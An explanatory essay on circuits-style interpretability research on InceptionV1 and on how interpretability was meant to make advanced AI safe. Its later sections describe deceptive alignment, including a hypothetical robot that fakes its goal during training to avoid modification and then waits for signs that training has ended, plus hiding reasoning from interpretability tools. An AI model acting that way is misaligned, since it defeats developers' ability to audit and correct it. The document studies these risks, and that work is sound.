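In the most laborious check, Cammarata sorted over 800 patches of photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379 of mixed3b. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves. But strong activations are extremely rare. The unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and Cammarata could find no curve in many of the weakly activating patches.

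*Curve Detectors* argues that weak activations should count less than strong ones because they have less effect on later layers. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1 at 90 positions and 30 at three others gets half its total activation from those three. With activations weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of unit 379's activity.

That leaves 45%, which is a lot for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves. *Curve Detectors* attributes this remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. The researchers made pictures of what had activated the neuron in some of the doubtful patches, and these showed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This partly supports their explanation, but they built the pictures from neurons in the previous layer, many of which detect curves and lines themselves, so the pictures may have been likely to contain curves anyway.

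The tests also showed that changes in angle or curvature too small for a person to notice could move an activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons don't quite cover every angle, and a plot of their responses has two large gaps. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found more curve features there with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions.

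Even so, the evidence that curves excite these neurons is very strong, and much better than what people usually offered for a neuron's meaning. A more serious worry is that the method works only for features people would have guessed in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* answers this with fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth pattern on the other. Nobody on the team had expected these neurons, but they make sense because they would help find the edge of a sharp object in front of a blurred background.

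### Dog heads facing left and right

Sceptics were more likely to doubt the features in circuits higher in the network. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognizing them. *Zoom In* describes a circuit across four layers that recognizes dогs' heads facing left or right. One set of neurons responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. At the end of the circuit, some neurons take positive input from both sets and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

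The three-pixel network from the beginning has the same structure, since A and B respond to opposite cases and C adds their outputs. Olah and colleagues call this structure "unioning over cases".

The researchers were surprised that training had produced this circuit, because a network could recognize a dog from any angle in a much cruder way, by looking for eyes, fur and a snout and ignoring how they are arranged. The circuit keeps track of the arrangement. For instance, the neurons for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. More direct connections also bypass the left and right pathways, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how the network recognizes dogs.

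*Zoom In* promised to test this account later by editing the weights. That June, Olah reported in his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. This result connects a neuron to the network's answers, which the seven arguments about curves do not. A stricter test would also measure how often the error occurs and confirm that the classification of animals facing left is unaffected.

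### Cars stored in dog neurons

One neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. It has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its kernel and from window detectors at the top. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, rather than keeping it in one neuron.

Olah and colleagues called this mixing of features superposition, and thought it explained where polysemantic neurons come from. They found it striking that the network had a clean car detector before it mixed car and dog features, which rules out the explanation that it couldn't tell the two apart. Their explanation was that superposition lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Pictures of cars rarely contain dogs, so a later layer can usually determine which one is present.

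Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which detects a different feature of dogs. The network could also store "car" by adding 0.1 to each neuron's activation when a car is present. A later neuron with a weight of 0.1 on each would then receive 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If there is no car but one dog neuron has an activation of 1, the later neuron receives only 0.1, which a small negative constant can cancel. The network has stored a 101st feature in 100 neurons, but this works only when few of the features are present together. If ten dog neurons each have an activation of 1, the later neuron receives 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as it would for a car.

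The direction for "car" is almost at right angles to the direction of each dog neuron, at about 84 degrees. A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions that are exactly at right angles to one another. If the angles can be slightly smaller or larger, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with *n*. A standard counting argument guarantees that a layer of 500 neurons has room for at least 11,000 directions, with every pair within 12 degrees of a right angle. For 1,000 neurons, the guaranteed minimum is over 240 million. A network couldn't use nearly that many at once, because the small overlaps would add up.

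Superposition makes reading weights seriously difficult. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, one weight (or one small grid of weights) covers 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings. Training may have made the weight positive because wheels are evidence for cars, while the other 24 pairs are side effects that other weights cancel out. Or several pairs may matter. A reader can't tell which from the weight alone, so the simple method that worked on curve detectors fails.

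*Zoom In* calls polysemantic neurons a "major challenge" for the research. It suggests that people might "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have a single meaning, or train networks that don't have polysemantic neurons. In 2020 nobody knew how common such neurons were or how to detect them without a person inspecting each one. In his talk, Olah also raised the possibility that some features are always a small part of many neurons, so someone inspecting the network one neuron at a time would never notice them.

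### Do other networks learn the same features?

The essay's claim of universality, that features and circuits recur across models, had the weakest support. Olah and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal. They show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and in simple networks they had trained from scratch.

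Earlier studies had found that neurons in different networks are often highly correlated, but correlated neurons can detect different things, such as fur in one network and dogs in another. Olah and colleagues wanted somebody to characterize several features carefully, find the same ones in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them, which they had not done themselves. Their examples all came from the early layers of convolutional networks trained on photographs, a much narrower range than "models and tasks" suggests. In his talk, Olah mentioned a possible exception, which was that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed largely to lack meaningful features.

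How much universality matters depends on what one wants from interpretability. If it is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to start again with every model, and the essay suggests concentrating on a few that are especially important to society and hoping that these "stop changing every year". They haven't stopped, so circuits research without universality would take a great deal of work. Still, the claims about features and circuits in InceptionV1 could be true even if no other network resembled it.

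Olah and colleagues also speculated that features first discovered in artificial networks might later be found in animals. Biologists already believed that brains contain curve detectors, and some neuroscientists suggested to the team that high-low frequency detectors might be worth looking for there too. The team thought that finding a feature in animals after an artificial network had revealed it would be extremely strong evidence for universality.

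### Treating a network like an organism

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field without a paradigm. Researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. Some wanted a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, and others wanted to test whether explanations help people, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had done with apartment prices. Olah and colleagues instead proposed a standard from natural science, in which a researcher makes a factual claim about a particular network and other people try to disprove it.

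Small circuits are well suited to this because anyone who understands one can make definite predictions about it. In the three-pixel network, for example, they can predict that changing C's weight on B from 1 to 0 will make C respond only when the left end is brighter. A single strip with a brighter right end and a nonzero C would refute the prediction. The circuit is small enough that one can even prove the result for every possible strip.

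This is a good answer to the complaint that interpretability is just people looking at pictures, but it takes a lot of work. Researchers learn very little about the whole network from a claim about one circuit. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about its circuits, but they did not show in the essay that this works for a full-sized model.

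They were less worried that much of their evidence was qualitative. The discovery of cells was qualitative too, and by their account microscopes were neglected for about fifty years before Robert Hooke's drawings turned them into a scientific tool.

### Writing the curve detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explained in full how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors. Edge detectors in the early layers feed into simple line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and small curve detectors. Those feed into the final curve detectors in layer mixed3b.

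To build a handwritten circuit, Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of an empty network according to the team's understanding of the algorithm, and Cammarata extended it. They did not copy the trained weights. The resulting network had hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit it imitates has roughly 50,000 weights, less than 1% of InceptionV1's total.

This is a much harder test than explaining the circuit in words, because someone writing a program can't skip the steps they don't understand. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones on drawings of curves with many different radii and angles, but did not reproduce their tolerance of different colours and textures. The team had therefore captured the main idea of the algorithm, but not everything that makes it work on photographs.

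It is less clear how well the handwritten neurons work inside InceptionV1. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, the team replaced the original neurons with them and "(mostly)" recovered the network's performance. Nanda gives no percentage, and lists as an open problem how much performance a handwritten version can recover, for instance if it also handles colour. "Mostly" is also ambiguous. If deleting the curve detectors reduces accuracy only slightly, even a mediocre replacement would leave performance mostly intact, so a proper test would compare the network containing the replacement with both the original network and one with the curve detectors deleted.

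The researchers first expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. They say this was because they kept finding more to study, and that the basics of a family of neurons are usually clear at a glance. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage of the early layers. But Olah also said that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network, and challenged the field to fully understand just one.

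### Objections in 2020

Readers who discussed *Zoom In* online were mostly enthusiastic, but several doubted that understanding the parts would lead to understanding the whole. One cited Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. It is easy to predict a single square's next state, but predicting a large random grid a million steps ahead seems to require running the whole thing.

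Another reader replied that neural networks, unlike random grids, learn from a world full of recognizable structure, such as trees and cars, so it is reasonable to expect them to reflect some of it. Someone else pointed out that even the Game of Life has many stable patterns that make it easier to predict. These are good reasons to expect meaningful features, but they don't show that a person who understood every feature could predict what a large network would do. Olah and colleagues had presented that only as a hope.

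A different objection concerned residual networks, or ResNets, in which each layer adds a change to a running total instead of replacing it. These networks can be extremely deep, and one commenter thought they looked more like a continuous "massaging" of the data than a series of recognizable steps. One of the essay's four networks with curve detectors is a ResNet, which partly answers the objection. But a curve detector near the input is limited evidence of what happens dozens of layers later.

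The objection most relevant to safety was that researchers might have convincing explanations for 95% of a network's weights but miss something important in the other 5%, such as a tendency to deceive people. One reply was to rebuild the network using only the 95% they understood. If the rebuilt network performed well, nobody would need the rest, and if it performed badly, the researchers would learn that they understood the network less well than they thought.

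Another reader doubted that anything as complicated as deception would end up in the obscure 5% by accident, and thought something would have to be hiding it. A critic answered that networks may contain important computations that are hard to untangle even though nothing is hiding them. The curve circuit had many small weights that nobody could explain, which makes this worry hard to dismiss. No one in the discussion could say how much of InceptionV1's accuracy depended on weights like those.

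## How was interpretability supposed to make advanced AI safe?

InceptionV1 only labelled photographs, so anyone studying it for safety needed some idea of how the work would help with far more capable systems. Olah had thought a lot about this but had published little of it. In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up their conversations in a post called *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in the comments. Olah gave much of the credit to Clarity, the interpretability team at OpenAI, and to the community around Distill, and added that not all of them would agree about safety.

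Hubinger lists four ways interpretability could help, in Olah's order of importance. Developers could audit a model before releasing it, design models deliberately, give feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and use models as microscopes, studying what they have learned instead of deploying them as agents.

### Auditing before release

Developers would inspect a finished model before anyone relied on it. If they found it had learned something dangerous, such as a stand-in for the intended goal that happened to work in training, they would discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a mulligan, the golf term for a free second shot. Ideally, developers would also run audits as they built increasingly capable systems.

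The value of retraining after a failed audit depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose an audit catches 90% of faulty models and never rejects a good one. If half of all trained models are faulty, about 9% of those that pass will be faulty. If 99% are faulty, the figure is about 91%, because the developers will usually keep retraining until a faulty one passes. This is one reason to follow Christiano's advice and treat the discovery of a catastrophic failure as a near miss.

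The Clarity team wanted audits that would find faults reliably, and it measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. Another researcher receives only the modified network and has to work out exactly what changed. The auditor can use interpretability tools but can't look at examples of the network's errors.

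Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault like this. If one picture in 10,000 contains both a dog and a cat, someone who tries 5,000 random pictures has about a 61% chance of never seeing such a picture. But the weights that turn "dog and cat" into "rifle" are there whatever picture the network is given, so someone able to read them could find the fault without testing a picture of both animals.

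Olah hoped that success in the game would carry over to real alignment problems. But the game is easier than a real audit because the auditor knows there is something to find. Mixing in some unmodified networks would correct for this and show how often the tools raise false alarms. It is harder to correct for another difference, which is that an image classifier does nothing to resist an audit, while the systems that safety researchers worry about might.

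### Designing models on purpose

Machine learning researchers mostly made progress by trying many changes to a model and keeping the ones that raised its score on a benchmark. Olah wanted them to improve a model by first working out why it succeeds, which should also tell them more about how it might fail.

Olah also expected a less direct benefit. If developers normally understood part of their models, the part they didn't understand might start to look alarming. Similarly, people who have only seen bridges built by piling up wood may not realize what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen an engineer analyze a structure, they will notice when nobody has done so.

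In the comments on Hubinger's post, Olah gave an example of how this could work. An experiment usually gives a researcher one or two bits of information about whether the model got better or worse, but examining the model's internals could provide far more. For instance, InceptionV1's detectors for three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests adding neurons there to improve how the model handles 3D shape. But Olah admitted that while the team was working this out, somebody else had added many layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and produced much better models.

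Deliberate design was far from competitive, and researchers had little incentive to pursue it because their careers depended on papers with record benchmark scores. Distill was partly an attempt to change those incentives by giving explanations and visualizations the status of academic publications. Olah also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already had experience tracing circuits and pathways and would find experiments much easier to run on artificial networks.

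### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

Olah thought developers could give a model feedback on how it reaches its decisions, much as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had already suggested this in 2018. People can train a model by rating its answers, but this may not help if the problem rarely shows up in the answers they see. Discrimination, for example, might be spread so thinly over a model's decisions that no single one looks wrong. With both kinds of feedback, people might be able to train the model to make the right decisions for the right reasons.

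This is technically feasible because almost all of the group's interpretability tools are differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a small change to each weight would alter the explanation. Training can therefore adjust the explanation in the same way it adjusts the answer.

Suppose the classifier that treated noodles as evidence of a wok has a noodle detector that adds 0.6 to the score for "wok". If every wok in the training photographs contains noodles, feedback on the labels will never discourage the classifier from relying on them. A developer who can see the detector's contribution could add a penalty for it, and training would then reduce it.

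Hubinger thought this could help with informed oversight, the problem that Taylor and colleagues had illustrated with plagiarized novels. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic way to describe how two models differ in terms of concepts. An overseer could use it to follow what a model learns from one stage of training to the next.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah complained that people in AI safety seemed to have accepted that somebody had to build very capable agents (systems that act in the world to achieve something) despite the danger. The alternative, which Nick Cammarata named "microscope AI", is to train a model to predict a body of data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and leave the actions to people.

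Users of Google Translate, for example, see only translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language the network had acquired. In 2015, Olah had compared visualizations of networks to a telescope, because people who look through a telescope learn about the stars as well as the telescope.

One commenter, Steven Byrnes, thought the important safety feature was that such a model doesn't consider the consequences of its own outputs, which rules out manipulation. Another pointed out that training the model might itself be unsafe. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore included a check during training that the model only predicts and does not pursue goals. The distinction between predicting and pursuing goals may not be clean, since a model that can answer "what is the best action for this person to take?" probably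 has to search for good actions.

Microscopes also can't do everything that agents can. Hubinger thought they would be useless for fine motor control and for small decisions too numerous to hire people to make, but might work well for running a company or directing research, where a few good decisions matter a great deal. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive and put most of his hope in the other approaches. Go would have been a natural place to try them. Players had learned a lot by watching strong programs play, but when Daniel Filan reviewed the post about a year later, he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside one.

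### Would stronger models be easier to read?

None of this works if powerful models can't be interpreted. According to Hubinger, one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety was that Olah thought very strong interpretability was possible. Olah imagined turning a model into readable, faithful code, something like compiling a program in reverse. The result would be much like the pseudocode Filan wanted, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system.

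In the discussion, Gabriel Goh, also on the Clarity team, described a test of faithfulness in which replacing the original network with the readable version should not change final accuracy.

Olah also had a theory about how interpretability changes as models improve, which Hubinger presents as a graph. The simplest models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat more capable models are much harder to interpret, because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused versions of them. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, and Olah expected this trend to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that, the concepts would remain clear but become increasingly alien to people, so interpretability would fall again.

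A reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that had far surpassed human players, belonged on the graph. Olah, offering only "wild speculation", guessed that it had abstractions no human player had anticipated, and hoped that people could understand them with enough effort. Even InceptionV1 had taught Olah a lot about telling dog breeds apart. Hubinger thought the fall at the end of the graph might disappear if AI systems helped the human overseer.

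This was a hypothesis, although it was drawn like a result. The post's only example of the upward slope is that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet, and those two networks differ in many ways besides how well they perform. It is also unclear what "capacity" means here, since Szegedy and colleagues had reported that InceptionV1 used one-twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Filan thought the evidence was weak for another reason. Image classifiers appeared to use nearly human concepts, but it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how a network constructs them.

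The theory makes testable predictions. If researchers trained a series of increasingly capable models of the same kind and the units became no easier to interpret, that would count against it. So would larger models having just as many neurons like the one for cats and cars, because the theory is that models confuse concepts when they lack capacity. Alien concepts in models well below human level would also count against it, since they are supposed to appear only in more capable models. Later studies tested some of these predictions.

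Clear concepts may not be enough. Filan pointed out that people easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists have difficulty recovering those concepts from the brain's wiring and chemistry.

### A model that behaves well until training ends

Hubinger says the mulligan helps as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Hubinger wrote with colleagues a few months earlier, explains how a model might come to attempt such deception.

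Training searches for a program that scores well, and that program may itself search for ways to achieve a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its goal can differ from the one the developers trained it for, because many goals lead to the same behaviour on the training examples. If the model also understands that training will alter it whenever it scores badly, it has a reason to score well, since an altered model might no longer pursue the same goal. In deceptive alignment, the model does what the developers want during training so that it can do something else later.

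The paper's example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its actual goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and the developers can modify it only after the first or second run. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B just once. If it goes to A twice, they leave it alone, and it can go to B on the remaining three runs. A robot that knows all this can therefore reach B most often by pretending, for the first two runs, that its goal is A.

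Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its weights, have some idea of what training is selecting for, and expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. A robot that cared only about the current run would go to B. They called their analysis speculative, and the robot is hypothetical.

Deceptive alignment makes interpretability seem more necessary. Once a model cooperates fully in training, its real goal hardly affects its outputs, so testing doesn't reveal the goal and further training does little to correct it. The model might wait for a sign that training is over before pursuing its real goal, and developers may be unable to remove every such sign. One such sign could be the factors of a huge number, if nobody could have computed them during training.

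Interpretability is much harder if a model hides its problems. Developers could try to select models by their internal workings, but Hubinger and colleagues wrote that this was out of reach, mainly because of the limits of transparency tools. They added that developers might have to be better at finding problems than the model was at hiding them. The auditing game tests this only partially, because a researcher can choose a fault that is difficult to find, but the network doesn't try to hide it.

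In 2020, Hubinger thought it plausible that inspecting the finished model would catch one that had innocently learned a stand-in for the right goal, but unlikely that it would catch a deceptive one. He proposed checking the model throughout training to prevent deception from arising. An overseer might also look for a simpler property that rules out deception. One candidate is myopia, meaning that the model chooses its output by a fixed standard without regard to the consequences. The plan is reasonable, but it involves training the model to pass the interpretability tools' checks.

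### Training a model to look right

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* proposed feedback on a model's decision process, but warned in the same passage that this might produce a model that fools the people using the interface. It noted that others had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another. It also said that training on such feedback would put interpretability tools in an adversarial setting.

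The wok classifier shows how this could happen without any intention to deceive. Noodles contributed 0.6 to the score through one detector, and the developer penalized that contribution. Training could then make the network ignore noodles, or it could spread the information over ten other neurons that each contribute 0.06. If the display leaves out anything below 0.1, noodles no longer appear in the explanation but still add 0.6 to the score. Both solutions avoid the penalty equally well, but the second performs better in training if noodles help the network get the right answer.

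Hubinger acknowledged that this kind of feedback might produce a model that only looks transparent, but thought it had the "huge benefit" of steering training away from models that nobody can interpret. The later overview repeated the concern that training might produce obfuscated models that pass the check just because they were optimized to.

Olah hoped interpretability would help developers both train and audit models, but these two uses conflict. A tool that developers have used to train a model is much less trustworthy for auditing that model, just as an exam is a poor test of students who have seen the questions. Developers could reserve some tools for the audit, but this helps only if those tools can detect things the others miss, and few good tools existed in 2019.

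### Would better understanding speed up AI?

Understanding models may help people build more powerful ones, which is bad for safety if nobody can control them yet. Olah accepted this risk and thought the benefits would probably outweigh it. In Hubinger's account, the main question is whether deliberate design can beat automated methods of finding good network designs. If it can, AI will advance faster, but researchers will also switch to a way of working that makes alignment easier. If it can't, neither effect occurs, but developers can still use interpretability tools for audits.

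One commenter, Raemon, was wary of the argument because it seemed so clever. Raemon suggested that completely opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, and that a moderate amount of understanding might be enough to build it but not to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, and that opaque methods were already quite powerful. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the straightforward effect of understanding a technology is that people build things that do what they want, and that more roundabout effects deserve less weight.

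Steven Byrnes distinguished understanding what a particular trained model is doing, which is great for safety, from understanding why one network design works better than another, which mostly helps capabilities. Olah replied that many people expected the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. He had asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted to learn from it how to improve their models. So the field would probably grow fastest once it began to speed up AI development.

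Olah's best argument was that deliberate design was so far behind trial and error that interpretability would bring significant benefits well before it accelerated anything. Olah would have been more cautious otherwise. This was a good reason to continue in 2019, but it would become weaker if the research succeeded. A milder form of Raemon's worry also remains after Hubinger's reply, since a team could learn where to add neurons without learning whether the model would deceive anyone.

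### From one image classifier to everything else

Critics often told Olah that the approach would fail on other kinds of models, such as those that process language, make plans, learn by reinforcement, or are enormous. Olah considered this a reasonable concern, more so for some kinds of model than others. But Olah thought that nobody in 2013 had expected so much progress on vision models, and that many people had believed it was impossible to really understand them. If critics set a harder test after each success, they might underestimate how tractable the problem was.

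This is a fair warning against calling something impossible, but it isn't evidence that the method scales. Filan, who was sympathetic enough to nominate the post for a review of the year's best, thought the strongest objection to the research was that people might not succeed in understanding powerful AI systems. The circuits work had depended on people inspecting weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale.

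Ben Pace, who helped run the forum where the discussion took place, also argued that a powerful model could be very hard to secure even if someone turned it into readable code the size of the Linux kernel. Software engineers have this trouble with any large program that nobody designed to be secure, even when they can read every line. Olah's reverse compilation would only let people start looking for the dangerous parts.

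The first three or so years of the work included many dead ends, such as an attempt to learn from very small networks. Olah admitted to being driven more by the beauty of the partial answers than by optimism.

### Optimists and pessimists in 2019

Shah had independently reached a view much like Olah's. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he predicted that AI systems would become more interpretable as they became more powerful, because they would increasingly use the features that people use. A classifier that is given only a narrow range of data can rely on odd features that happen to work there, such as what Shah called a detector for "lemon tennis balls". A system that has to handle much more of the world would need concepts like objects, causes and three-dimensional space.

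It would probably also need the concept of deception. Shah imagined researchers running feature visualization on a neuron in a future system and finding that it responds when one person in a dialogue is trying to deceive another. Such a neuron wouldn't necessarily reveal when the model itself is deceiving someone.

Shah called the argument "sketchier" than his main reason for optimism and described parts of it as raw intuition. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so people would notice problems and fix them. He guessed, very roughly, a 90% chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. Interpretability accounts for only part of that estimate.

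In a later issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah guessed that systems up to perhaps ten times as intelligent as people would still use concepts people can understand, and that people should get help from those systems with anything much stronger. Shah also wrote that the argument about interpretability would be quite weak if AI progress jumped suddenly, because there might be no period in which people could practise on slightly weaker systems.

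Christiano was also optimistic about using interpretability, verification and adversarial training to make a model's actual goal match the one its developers intended, according to the summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, which describes MIRI as pessimistic. He had called the same three approaches very difficult in 2018, which is consistent with his optimism because he also thought that many technical problems look hopeless until somebody has spent ten years on them.

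Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, gave a blunt version of the pessimistic view in November 2019, when he took questions from the public and was asked about the general motivation behind MIRI's research. He answered that ordinary machine learning will produce systems that are "completely uninterpretable", so nobody will be able to correct the goals they have learned. Their goals will also shift as they improve themselves, much as a ten-year-old who had mind-altering drugs and could perform brain surgery on himself might not turn into a physicist. He said that neither transparency tools nor adversarial training can fix this, and that the only hope is to understand much better what people are doing when they build such systems.

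This passage is one employee's account of why MIRI's approach made sense, not MIRI's official position. Shlegeris introduced the session, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, by saying that the answers would represent personal views and that colleagues would not check them, and the answer itself repeats the disclaimer. Other people at MIRI put more effort into transparency. By May 2020, its research fellows included Hubinger, whose overview of safety proposals that month examined several that depended on transparency tools.

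The optimists and Shlegeris disagreed about a part of Olah's graph for which nobody had data. Olah and Shah expected systems around human level to be readable, while Shlegeris, in the answer about MIRI, assumed that powerful systems would not be. Shah relied on intuitions about useful concepts and Olah on a few image classifiers, while Shlegeris gave no evidence. A reader noticed that Shlegeris had explained why the usual approach would fail but not why another would succeed, so even if the pessimists were right about opacity, someone still had to find a different way to build AI that worked.

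The two sides hadn't argued with each other much. Bergal reported in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that many of the optimistic researchers said they did not understand MIRI's views well.

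## Did the claims survive later tests?

Olah and colleagues had invited others to disprove their claims, and from 2020 several groups tried. The first tests examined feature visualization, mostly in InceptionV1. Later tests covered larger vision models and language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

### Do the pictures help people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can predict what activates a unit. Each participant saw images that strongly activate one of InceptionV1's channels and images that have the opposite effect. The participant then chose which of two new photographs also strongly activates the channel. The example images were either synthetic, made by feature visualization, or photographs from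 ImageNet.

Participants got 82% right with the synthetic images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the images clearly contain useful information. But they got 92% right with the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, and were also faster and more confident. People who knew about such networks did no better than laypeople. Channels hand-picked for their clear images were not significantly easier than random ones, which is some evidence that the published images were not just a flattering selection.

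The photographs had an advantage in this test because a participant who has seen dogs on grass can pick another dog on grass without knowing whether the fur or the grass matters. Feature visualization was supposed to clear up that kind of confusion.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested how well feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activates a channel, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that activates the channel more. Someone who knows that the channel responds to fur should choose the version where the fur is still visible.

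Participants recruited online got 60% right without any example images, perhaps because the main object in a photograph often matters. Synthetic images raised this to 68%, while photographs, partly blurred photographs, and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images each raised it to 66% or 67%. Feature visualization therefore had no substantial advantage over photographs, even on the kind of question where its supporters most expected one.

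The scores in the first experiment may also be somewhat inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) noted that people can pick the right photograph by elimination, because the images with the opposite effect show what the unit does not respond to. They ran a similar test but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% on units from one network and about 54% on units from another.

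The task also used the photographs with the most extreme activations, which made it as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tried slightly less extreme photographs on two versions of the ResNet-50 network. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and fell sharply with photographs.

The evidence supports, within limits, the claim that the pictures inform people. The pictures help people recognize what activates a unit most strongly, but show little about the moderate activations that make up much of its ordinary behaviour. Photographs are at least as good for recognizing what activates a unit most strongly.

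### Can the pictures mislead?

A clear feature visualization can still be misleading about what a unit does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations almost meaningless. They modified InceptionV1 so that units in its last layer produced pictures of unrelated objects or the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This worked because the images generated during feature visualization look so unlike photographs that a network can process the two differently.

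The researchers also tested whether pictures from the original InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with, had a similar problem. They used pictures for units in the last layer, where each unit corresponds to a known label. If the picture for "cat" shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs with the same label score 1 on average and two with different labels score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the pictures scored about 0, meaning that the activations for the cat picture were no more like those for a photograph of a cat than those for a photograph of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third.

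Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion seems too broad, because they tested one method on the units furthest from the input. A curve detector in mixed3b depends on far fewer layers, and the evidence for it included drawings, photographs and weights as well as feature visualization. The result is still a serious problem for visualizations of whole objects.

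They also proved a more general result. Suppose a user knows which images give a unit its lowest and highest activations, *f*<sub>min</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub>, and knows both values. The user can always guess the midpoint for a new image, and will never be wrong by more than

(*f*<sub>max</sub> − *f*<sub>min</sub>) / 2

According to the theorem, no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows the unit belongs to a neural network.

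Two units that each respond to a single pixel illustrate why. The first unit's activation stays close to 0 until the pixel's brightness reaches 0.9, then rises steeply to 1. The second unit's activation rises almost to 1 by a brightness of 0.1, then rises slowly. Feature visualization gives a white pixel as the best image for both units and a black pixel as the worst. But a grey pixel activates the second unit almost fully and the first hardly at all. A user who knew that each unit's response was a straight line could predict it exactly, but units in real networks are not that simple.

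The proof means that a picture needs support from other evidence. It covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that the pictures are usually wrong, and participants in the earlier experiments did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had used it in a similar way on the dog-fur unit, checking the pictures against photographs.

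The causal claim therefore holds only for what raises a unit's activation. The evidence contradicts the broader assumption that such a picture shows how the network processes ordinary photographs.

### Are stronger models easier to read?

Olah predicted in a graph that models would become easier to interpret as they approached human-level performance. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this on nine vision models, using Borowski and colleagues' task. The largest model had 89 million weights, about 13 times as many as the smallest, InceptionV1. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers chose 84 random units from each model and collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

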